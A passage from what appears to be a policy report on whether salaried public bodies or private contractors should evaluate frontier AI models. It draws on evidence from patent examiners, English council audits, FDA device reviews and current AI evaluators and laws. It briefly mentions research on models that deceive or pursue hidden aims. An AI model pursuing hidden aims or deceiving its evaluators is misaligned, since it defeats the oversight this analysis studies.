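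An AI institute whose government hopes to attract AI companies could face similar pressure. A second institute with no stake in those companies' investment could provide a useful check.

### The next job

Many patent examiners leave after a few years to join law firms that file patent applications. An examiner earning $75,000 to $104,000 after two years might move to a job with a starting salary of up to $160,000 if they have a law degree. The examiner and the firm that filed an application each know who the other is.

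*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent decisions to the examiners' later employers. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing the same examiner's decisions on different firms and adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. Applications were assigned at random, so examiners could not pick out a favoured firm's best ones.

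Examiners might also come to admire a firm because its applications happened to be good, and apply for a job there for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann use three further tests to make this less likely:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that did not hire them but had offices near the one that did. The grant rate was about 5 points higher for firms in the same postal area.
- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged about 16 points in years when private employment grew strongly, but 7 points when growth was weak and jobs were scarce.
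- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but imperfect measure of quality. Together, these results are strong evidence that the prospect of a job influenced examiners' decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that no explicit bargain was needed, since an examiner may avoid annoying someone they hope to work for.

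Examiners who later became patent practitioners handled only 7% of the applications, which limited the effect on the patent office as a whole. Almost every company an AI evaluator examines is also a plausible employer, so this conflict of interest could affect a much larger share of the work.

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, suggests the opposite. Former SEC staff often represent companies before the agency. A study cited by Chicago Booth, a business school, counted 789 notices of such work over five years. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary of the result, law firms that defend companies against the agency hire its harsher prosecutors.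 An SEC lawyer who wants such a job may therefore gain by winning difficult cases.

Career-concerns theory predicts this if employers can see officials' skill. A trial is public, and the opposing lawyers can judge how well the SEC's lawyer performed. A law firm also gains from hiring someone who can build a strong case, because its clients want to defeat such cases. Law firms can see a patent examiner's skill too, but refusing a patent harms a client of the firm that might later hire the examiner.

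The two findings may be compatible. The SEC study did not examine how lawyers treated the particular companies they might later defend, so a lawyer could be tough in general and gentle with a few. Something similar seems to have happened at the patent office. Overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, which might mean that these examiners were better except when a future employer was involved. But they also granted more patents in general, so the citations are weak evidence that they were stricter.

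Results at other agencies vary. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find evidence of capture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the revolving door can look more or less desirable depending on the agency. Even at the SEC, some researchers worry that division heads who come from industry bring its outlook with them.

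An AI evaluator could face both incentives. Finding a striking new attack should improve their chances of a job with a developer. But when they have to decide whether an ambiguous result is serious enough to delay a release, they may gain nothing by being strict and could lose a friend at the company. The revolving door would then encourage evaluators to search skilfully for problems but judge them leniently. An institute could respond by giving the final judgement to people who don't expect to work for a developer, or by barring staff from evaluating a company's models while they are negotiating a job there.

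A general ban on later jobs could do more harm than good. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that it might discourage talented people from becoming examiners. They add that the hope of a better job may lead examiners to work significantly harder, but they can't tell from their data whether this extra effort outweighs the bias.

Private examiners also have an incentive to favor companies that might hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe two studies of credit analysts who left to join companies they had rated. Both found that the analysts had given those companies slightly higher ratings, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in one study. The other study, however, found that such analysts were more accurate overall. Hiring a contractor instead of a public employee therefore doesn't remove this incentive.

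### Whether examiners get better

Patent examiners seem to improve with practice once the office stops cutting the time they get for each application. Their grant rate rose at first when they reached GS-14, the highest grade in the main analysis, then fell by about 2 percentage points by the fifth or sixth year and by 7 points from the ninth year on. Examiners also tended to use obviousness rejections more the longer they stayed in each grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners were learning to build stronger grounds for rejection, and that each earlier promotion had interrupted this learning by reducing their time per application.

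This happened while pay was nearly fixed, which counts against the idea that salaried officials have no reason to get better at their work. But other explanations are possible, such as examiners becoming stricter without becoming more accurate. Few examiners stay in the middle grades for long, so the evidence on those grades comes from examiners who were promoted slowly. The evidence also concerns how well individuals use existing methods.

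Evidence that public agencies invest in new methods is harder to find. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a longer deadline gives an agency room to try different techniques, but they measured only the timing and safety of approvals. More time could make reviews more thorough without changing how reviewers assess a drug. The researchers also note that the drug regulator began following the review deadlines less strictly in March and April 2008, around the time their earlier study appeared.

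Outsiders could discover many of these weaknesses because the agencies kept records of individual decisions. Frakes and Wasserman obtained lists of examiners and their pay grades through freedom of information requests, and Carpenter put his raw data online so that others could check it. The same scrutiny would be possible for an AI institute if it recorded how long each evaluation took, who carried it out and what was later discovered about the model. Some of those details might have to stay secret for years, but an auditor within government could still use them.

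## Cases in which public bodies and contractors did the same work

Most of the evidence so far compares private auditors with other private auditors, or officials with other officials. In a few fields, public employees and private firms have done the same job, at the same time or one after the other. English local government is the most instructive case, because salaried public auditors examined most councils until 2012 and private firms have done all the audits since.

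### English councils before and after 2012

English councils, police bodies and fire authorities must publish accounts every year and have an outside auditor examine them. Until the reforms, a public body called the Audit Commission chose the auditors. Its own staff did about 70% of the audits of larger bodies and five private firms did the rest, according to RAND Europe's *Assessing the impact of changes to the local audit regime* (2018), a study for the ministry responsible for local government. Since the Commission chose the auditor in both cases, the main difference was who employed the people doing the audit.

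The Commission also graded the work of the firms and of its own in-house practice. Its grades for 2011/12 combined audit quality with compliance with its rules. Two firms received green, while three firms and the in-house practice received amber, which still counted as acceptable. This is the most direct comparison in the English record, and it suggests that the salaried auditors were about as good as the typical firm. The comparison is rough because there were only three possible grades and the Commission was grading its own staff, although if it had favoured them, it would presumably have given them green.

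In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Commission. Two years later four firms won five-year contracts for the in-house practice's work, and its staff moved to private employers. Fees fell by 40% at the same time. The annual cost of the whole regime fell from almost £249 million in 2009/10 to an estimated £87 million in 2014/15. Much of that saving came from ending the Commission's inspections and performance assessments, so it is weak evidence about whether private auditors were more efficient.

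The new arrangement seemed to work at first. When RAND Europe surveyed finance directors in 2015 and 2016, 75% considered their audit value for money, and more than 84% were satisfied with how promptly auditors reported. However, only 23% of those invited replied, and finance directors are not the best judges of whether auditors examined their departments closely enough. Several firms warned that fees were too low to last. They also expected further fee cuts to reduce their ability to "add value", which probably means they would first drop work beyond the required minimum.

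Serious delays followed. Redmond's *Time for reform* (2020) reports that auditors missed the deadline for 40% of audits. *Local authority financial reporting and external audit* (2020), from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, counts more than 200 late audits out of 487 for 2018/19. For 2022/23, just 1% of local bodies, about five of nearly 500, published audited accounts by the original deadline, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*.

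The government cleared the backlog by setting final dates, called backstops, by which bodies had to publish their accounts even if the audit was incomplete. An auditor without enough evidence would then disclaim, which means declining to give an opinion. After a disclaimer, it may take several years before an auditor can give a clean opinion again, according to the *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), the company that took over the appointment of auditors. Eichler (2026) reports in *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps* that in June 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, disclaimed the consolidated accounts of the whole public sector for 2024-25 because of the problems in local government.

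### What caused the delays

Outsourcing and the 40% fee cut came in the same year, so simply comparing audits before and after 2012 can't separate their effects. Private firms had audited nearly a third of the larger bodies under the Commission and had received acceptable grades. Outsourcing moved existing staff to new employers, so their expertise was not immediately lost, and most audits still finished on time in the first few years. The change of employer is therefore unlikely to have caused the delays by itself. It could still have contributed slowly if firms trained fewer specialists than the Commission would have.

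There is better evidence that low fees were a problem. Sir Tony Redmond, a former local government ombudsman, reviewed the system for the ministry in 2020. He estimated that fees were at least 25% too low, according to *Tools for the job*, published by the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors. As fees fell, firms spent less time on each audit, and auditors had little reason to specialise in work that contributed little to their firms' profits.

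Suppose a council paid £100,000 in 2011/12 and £60,000 after the cut. If £60,000 was 25% less than an adequate fee, the adequate fee would have been £80,000, and about half of the saving was sustainable. The sustainable share may have been larger, because later tenders reduced fees further and the fees Redmond judged in 2020 were probably below £60,000. But his 25% figure was a minimum, so the share may also have been smaller. His estimate does not show that the old fees were right, or that private firms had found no genuine savings.

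Low fees were only partly responsible for the staff shortages. The National Audit Office's *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* attributes late audits to a lack of capacity in the market, increasingly complex accounts and higher auditing standards. A former district auditor, writing in The MJ, a local government magazine, adds that regulators' demands had made each audit more laborious. He says the accounting regulator's first fine for a local public audit, in January 2022, also changed how auditors behaved. A firm that is paid a fixed fee and newly fears fines has good reason to check more and finish later. The government had also brought the deadline forward by two months for the 2017/18 accounts, so some audits that missed the new deadline would have met the old one.

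Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not follow England's reforms, so they provide a comparison for the same period. Scotland and Wales kept central oversight and performed better, according to the Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Local Government Auditor's Report 2026* (2026) records clean opinions for all 11 councils for 2024-25. These results weaken the view that harder accounting rules or a general shortage of auditors made England's collapse inevitable. However, 11 councils are much easier to manage than England's nearly 500 bodies, and fees also differ between the nations. Scotland also appoints private firms to some of its audits, so the successful systems have a strong public body in charge but do not always use public employees to do the work.

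Low fees and rising demands probably caused most of the damage. Outsourcing made the system less able to respond, because it left no public employer to train specialists or move them to where audits were falling behind. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The failure also differed from the leniency of garages and rating agencies. Nearly all councils let PSAA choose their auditor, so firms had little to gain from pleasing a particular council. The firms mostly failed to finish their audits, and regulators and the public could see this. A similar contract for AI evaluation would need to pay enough to attract staff, as well as protect evaluators from pressure by the developer. Delay would do more harm in AI evaluation, because a developer may release a model and replace it before the evaluation is finished, whereas a council's 2022/23 accounts stay the same while they wait for an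 auditor.

### Where the return to a public body stands

Redmond recommended a small, focused new public regulator for local audit and insisted that it would not be a second Audit Commission, according to the accountancy publication AB magazine. The government of the time decided against creating it, but a later government took up a similar idea in the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act, which provides for a Local Audit Office and became law on 29 April 2026 (Poole and De Nictolis, *The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026*, 2026).

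The Local Audit Office opened around the start of December 2026 and will take on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). It will appoint auditors, oversee them and set their standards. Ministers can already ask it to examine authorities that are consistently late or produce inadequate accounts. Its first chair is Bill Butler, who warned MPs in June about the state of local audit when he was chair of PSAA (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

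Private firms still do the audits, and PSAA had extended their contracts until 2030, according to MHCLG's transition plan, *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025). The plan also describes powers for the Office to provide audits itself, set up a company to do so, or work with a firm. The government's overview, *Local audit reform*, still lists "enabling public provision of audit" among the reforms to be introduced in stages. So England has restored a public body that chooses and supervises auditors, but not yet a public workforce of auditors.

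If the Office begins auditing, it will supervise firms while competing with them, as the Commission did. MHCLG promises a clear separation between the Office's regulatory and operational roles. The overlap would also help, because a body that does some audits itself learns how long they take. That would make it harder for firms to overcharge and for ministers to believe that unrealistically low fees are enough.

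### Private reviewers of medical devices

The FDA allows private organisations to do some of the work of its salaried medical device reviewers. Many moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since a pilot scheme in 1996, manufacturers of eligible devices have been able to take their applications to an accredited private reviewer. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, but the reviewer only makes a recommendation, and the FDA decides.

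The agency has 30 days to decide after it receives a private reviewer's recommendation, compared with a target of 90 days for applications that its own staff review. Comparing these figures exaggerates the time saved, because the private review is finished before the 30 days begin. The scheme also excludes the riskiest devices, including those that keep patients alive, so private reviewers receive easier applications on average. A fair test of speed would compare similar devices and count from the day the manufacturer first applied to the agency or a private reviewer.

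For years, agency staff also routinely rechecked the private reviewers' work. This protected against careless or lenient recommendations but used up much of the time the scheme was meant to save. Suppose an agency reviewer would need 40 hours for each application, or 4,000 hours for 100 of them. Spending 20 hours rechecking every private review would still take the agency 2,000 hours, while repeating a random tenth of the reviews in full would take 400. In 2017 Congress told the agency to stop routine re-review, and in 2020 the agency published guidance on how it would do so, relying more on accrediting and supervising reviewers.

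It is much less clear which reviewers make better decisions. Nobody appears to have sent the same applications to both and compared the results. Comparing recalls of faulty devices is a poor substitute, because the two groups review different devices. The scheme shows that an agency can safely delegate the work of a review while making the final decision itself, at least if it keeps staff who can recognise a bad review. It can't show that private reviewers would be reliable without an agency checking their work.

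### State auditors and accounting firms

American state and local governments that spend large amounts of federal money must have an annual "single audit" of their accounts and their compliance with federal rules. Government auditors do some of these audits and private accounting firms do others, so researchers can compare how the two groups report on similar governments.

Dennis Lopez and Gary Peters compared government and private auditors of cities and counties in *Internal Control Reporting Differences Among Public and Governmental Auditors* (2010). They found that government auditors were more likely to report problems with internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and theft. Private firms may have reported fewer problems because they worried about losing clients. But the government auditors may also have examined places with weaker controls, or had a lower threshold for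 calling something a problem. As with the government auditors in Indonesia, a long list of findings does not necessarily mean that the auditor found the important problems.

In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, reported that 34% of the governmental audits by private accountants that it reviewed did not satisfactorily meet professional standards. It did not apply the same check to state auditors, so the figure is not evidence that state auditors would have done better.

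The most careful check was the *National Single Audit Sampling Project*, which a council of federal inspectors general published in 2007. Reviewers examined the records of 208 randomly selected audits in two groups, based on how much federal money the audited body had spent.

| Quality of the audit | $50 million or more | Less than $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% |
| Limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% |
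| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% |

Common faults included failing to document tests of internal controls and of compliance with federal rules. An auditor who ran these tests but kept no record of them would have looked the same as one who skipped them, so the figures may overstate how much work was missing. The headline results divide audits by size rather than by who did them, so they can't settle the comparison between government and private auditors either. They are better evidence for the value of back-checks, because around half of the smaller audits were unsatisfactory in some way and the people who relied on them had mostly not noticed.

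### A rule drawn from nine industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine existing oversight regimes to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. They started with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation as measured by patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. The cases are aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The regime for online platforms is the EU's, and the rest are American.

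Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and a public body judges the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies tend to do more where an industry is concentrated in a few firms and where what they call criticality is high. Criticality has four parts: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information involved.

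From this pattern they derive a three-step rule:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, use a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. Use an auditor chosen by the auditee only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large volume of audits favours private auditors, provided that they do not need sensitive information.
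3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in testing AI models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially when the tests need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave most audits of governance and security, along with standardised tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, to a private market under public oversight. They would also accept contractors for the most critical work if a public body, rather than the developer, appoints them, so their proposal is less favourable to salaried examiners than the paper's title might suggest.

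One estimate of how many people a public body would need comes from scaling the number of public staff in the American regimes to the size of the country's AI industry, estimated at $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
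| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The paper concludes that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of staff if AI remains highly critical and concentrated. Estimates based on the three most critical regimes in the table differ by a factor of up to 20, so "hundreds" is a very rough estimate. The figure for company accounts also seems to omit most of the staff of the board that inspects accounting firms, which employs hundreds of people. Supervising private auditors may therefore take many more officials than the table suggests.

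Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry's revenue need not determine how many audits it requires. Another method is to estimate how many auditors the work would take. They assume that some tests could require up to a dozen auditors per threat. An institute examining ten threats at once could then need about 120 people, plus managers and supervisors for private auditors. The total again reaches the hundreds fairly quickly, but this estimate depends as heavily on its assumptions as the one based on revenue.

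### What a comparison of cases cannot establish

The nine cases show who audits what, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is largely effective if its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. If governments had assigned the work badly, following the rule would repeat their mistakes.

Nine cases are also too few to show which condition matters. Nuclear security is dangerous, secret and concentrated, so either the danger or the secrecy might explain the government's involvement. Political history could explain it too, because governments often build an agency after a disaster and then keep it. Some of the measurements are crude. The measure of uncertainty about risk, for example, depends partly on the number of pages in the relevant technical standards.

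Summary scores can hide who does the work. The American aviation regulator is formally heavily involved in certification, but it has long delegated many of the checks to manufacturers' employees. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how it had supervised that arrangement.

The biggest uncertainty is where AI itself falls in this comparison. Stein and colleagues score it between 1.7 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the conditions. The lower figure is below power-grid cybersecurity (1.86), and the higher one is above nuclear cybersecurity (2.66). Someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous and someone who fears a catastrophe could both apply the rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

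### Which conditions favour each side

High risk to outsiders is a strong reason not to let auditees choose their own auditors. The nine regimes fit this, but the Gujarat experiment and the data on garages and bond ratings support it better. Neither set of evidence shows that salaried examiners would do better than government-appointed contractors, and the English grades for 2011/12 suggest little difference between the two.

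When the work involves secrets, it matters more that the examiners are few and vetted than who employs them. Governments give security clearances to private contractors as well as to officials. Public bodies still have some advantage, because officials have no other clients who might benefit from what they learn, though this rests mostly on common practice and common sense.

A large volume of routine work favours contractors. Device review suggests that using them can save public staff time if a public body checks the results selectively, although there is little evidence on quality. The English case suggests that the fee must also cover the cost of the work. Some of RAND Europe's interviewees had also feared gaps in coverage for smaller bodies and remote areas, which firms might find less attractive. In AI evaluation, similar gaps might affect small developers, or updates to old models that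 nobody expects to be interesting.

Either a public body or a private firm could be better at supplying rare skills. A firm can pay specialists more, but it has little reason to maintain a speciality that brings in almost no profit, as English councils discovered. A public body can keep specialists through years of low demand if its budget and pay scales allow. Stein and colleagues treat the choice as depending on who already has the skills or can build them, which is sensible but untested.

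The balance between public and private auditors may also shift as a field matures. Stein and colleagues report that in aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private auditors. They warn that the private auditors who learn the most may not share what they learn. This is a reason for public examiners to do difficult new evaluations themselves, even where contractors could do them equally well, so that the government learns enough to write the next standard. The argument assumes that methods eventually settle, but those for testing frontier models may keep changing for as long as the models do.

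## Pay, funding and legal powers of today's AI evaluators

The EU AI Office can order a developer to let it examine a model. AISI, CAISI and private evaluators depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer unhappy with one evaluation can make the next one difficult or impossible. Several new laws regulate private auditing, but they generally let the developer choose the auditor and pay the fee.

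### What the government institutes can demand

British ministers created AISI in 2023 without an act of Parliament and can change its tasks the same way. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. Besides testing models, it studies safeguards, advises the government and funds outside research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of a £15 million research fund it launched in 2025. The fund pays outside researchers, not AISI's testers, but it gives AISI another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it tests.

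CAISI was also created by the executive, and it is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Its parent, NIST, has a statutory duty to develop voluntary AI standards but no power to make a developer submit a model. When the Commerce Department gave the centre the name CAISI in June 2025, it also made it industry's main point of contact in government and asked it to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This mix of duties may weaken the centre's incentive to find dangers, as Dewatripont and colleagues' theory predicts, but it may also help the centre get access to unreleased models.

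Only the AI Office has testing powers in statute. The Commission can carry out or commission evaluations of general-purpose models, and can demand documents and technical access, including to source code, from their developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But it can order an evaluation only if documents leave it unsure whether a developer is complying, or if it is investigating a large-scale risk. The power is therefore better suited to pursuing a suspected problem than to testing every model before release.

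The Office is the public body with the strongest powers, but it buys some of the expertise it needs to use them. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding, AI adoption or other parts of the Act. That year it offered around €9 million in contracts for outside help in evaluating dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

### Pay compared with the AI companies

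In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. In the most senior posts, a special allowance made up more than half of total pay. Most career officials in the United States could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025. Anthropic was advertising research jobs from around $300,000, excluding equity.

AISI's top rate was worth about $190,000 a year, so someone who held such a post for five years instead of taking a $300,000-a-year job would give up roughly $550,000 before tax, and probably far more once shares are included. According to Besley and Ghatak's theory, the people who still apply should tend to care about the mission. But the gap also makes a later job at a developer more tempting. It is proportionally about as large as the gap that patent examiners faced, and those examiners were lenient towards the firms that later hired them.

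AISI could afford to narrow the pay gap for its most important staff. Paying 50 senior examiners an extra £80,000 a year each would cost £4 million, about 6% of its budget, so civil service pay rules are probably a bigger obstacle than money. For CAISI, paying 50 people an extra $100,000 each would use half of the $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024.

### Who pays the private evaluators

METR does not charge developers for evaluations, so it avoids the fee that made garages and rating agencies lenient, but it does accept free access to their models and free computing credits. It is funded by donations, including about $17 million promised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. Yet METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep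 working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says other evaluators have told her they feel they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

These remarks suggest that evaluators who refuse a developer's money still face much of the pressure while the developer controls their access, though they don't show that anyone softened a finding. Developers can also influence publication. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

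Irregular sells its services to developers. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The prospect of growth gives Irregular a reason to protect its reputation. But Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, so it might not welcome a report that delayed a major OpenAI release.

Apollo Research began in 2023 with money from donors. It has since worked with OpenAI on a way to train models not to pursue hidden aims. Such projects probably teach evaluators a lot about how models deceive, which helps them improve their tests. But the projects also give an evaluator a stake in whether the training works, so someone else should test the result.

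In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. One evaluator could then notice what another missed, provided the developer could not suppress either report.

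### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act also contains rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, 2026), which should make it harder for a developer to withhold information from an auditor or hide a bad report.

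But a compliance audit is different from a search for dangerous capabilities. The act requires developers to write a safety framework covering subjects such as catastrophic risk and cybersecurity, and leaves them considerable freedom over what to put in it. A diligent auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had met every commitment in its framework, even if those commitments were minimal.

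### California's two laws

Accounts of California's SB 813 contradict one another because the bill changed so much. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records its successive versions. In an early one, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped this presumption and gave the supervisory role to a new state commission. In August 2026 they removed the commission too, a change that BSA, a software industry association, welcomed.

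Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, which is true of the liability shield it describes but not of the bill itself.

Under the law, California's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out the kind of fee in Bolton and colleagues' model, which depends on a good verdict, but an auditor still has an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again.

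In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the state's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives developers less reason to be audited than the original bill's presumption did, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor. Suppose a clean report would save a developer $50 million in expected damages under the original bill, but only $5 million under the enacted law. If a thorough audit cost $8 million in fees and delays, the developer would buy one voluntarily only under the original bill. It would then choose its auditor knowing that a clean report was worth $50 million.

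The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls and processes companies need to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts these audits must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not assess systems they materially helped design, and they must keep their documentation for ten years. They must also report what they did not assess and where they lacked access, which makes it harder for an auditor and a developer to agree not to look for problems. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

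The bill's rules on later jobs became weaker as it passed through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so they could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. Patent examiners favoured firms that merely had offices near their future employer, which suggests that leniency can begin long before any job negotiation.

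The definition of an audit may also leave out much of what evaluators do. Measuring how well an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack is not obviously an audit of internal controls, unless another law requires the measurement. METR's and Irregular's most important work could therefore remain largely outside these rules.

Newsom has ordered state officials to move faster than the laws require. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, gives May 1, 2027 as the new deadline for the IVO criteria. The statute's deadline was January 2028. The summary gives both May and December 2027 as deadlines for opening the auditor registry.

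### How the other schemes compare

Connecticut has approved a pilot in which its consumer protection department may license up to five IVOs. According to an AI Frontiers essay, certification would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. The essay also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. These IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. In both schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO.

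Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They don't have to if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter if evaluators remain scarce. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

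| Scheme | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who normally chooses and pays? | What do public officials do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Enforce rules on access and publication |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Developer | Register auditors and designate IVOs |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Developer | Approve up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | It would be for the largest developers | Developer | License IVOs and receive their reports |
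| EU Code of Practice | For signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer | Enforce the AI Act and run their own evaluations if necessary |
| White House accord | No | Developer | Little, since it is not legally binding |

The schemes differ much more in whether developers must be audited than in who selects the auditor. Gujarat's old system also had compulsory audits, qualified auditors and rules on independence, but many of its audit reports were false.

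### What California's experts recommended

Newsom also asked four experts how to strengthen the state's laws. In their 85-page report, released on November 18, 2026, they try to ensure that audits are accurate and not regulatory theatre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The group supports licensed private auditors, which is unsurprising because one member, Gillian Hadfield, helped develop the idea of regulatory markets.

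The group wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the group also suggests considering a system in which officials assign auditors to developers.

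Compulsory testing would close the largest gap in California's present laws, and assigning auditors to developers would remove developers' main way of rewarding leniency. But the group only asks the state to consider assigning auditors, so legislators could make audits compulsory and still let developers choose their auditors. More companies would then buy reports mainly to satisfy the law, and they might prefer a lenient auditor.

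Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan argued that strong requirements can prevent companies from testing models just for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views, since compulsory audits there became reliable only under stronger rules on how auditors were assigned, paid and checked.

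Newsom's order also asked about placing IVO staff inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could see how a model changed during training and which tests the developer chose not to run. But daily contact with the developer's staff might lead the evaluator to adopt their view of ambiguous results. That risk would be smaller if evaluators moved between companies and people outside the company wrote the final judgement.

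### The case for private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors for their expertise and speed, and to avoid concentrating power in the state. AI Frontiers summarizes the first two arguments fairly, although it opposes letting developers choose their auditors. Agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and rules written in advance fall behind the technology. Private verifiers are closer to it, and competition gives them a reason to keep up.

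The pay figures support the argument about expertise, at least in the United States. A private evaluator can offer a specialist $300,000, while CAISI must follow federal pay limits. AISI is a partial counterexample, because it pays far less than the companies but has still built its own tools and simulated networks. Public supervisors also need experts, and if private firms are hiring the best ones, a supervisor may have to conduct some evaluations itself to attract capable people.

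Under SB 813, an applicant to become a private auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods and, once designated, reports any changes to the state each year. It can apparently adopt a better test without waiting for officials to write a new rule, so private auditors could move quickly even though legislation is slow. But an auditor could also replace a demanding test with an easier one, and the state might not hear about it for a year. A government institute that isn't bound by detailed rules can also change its tests quickly, so the need for speed is more an argument against detailed regulation than against using public employees.

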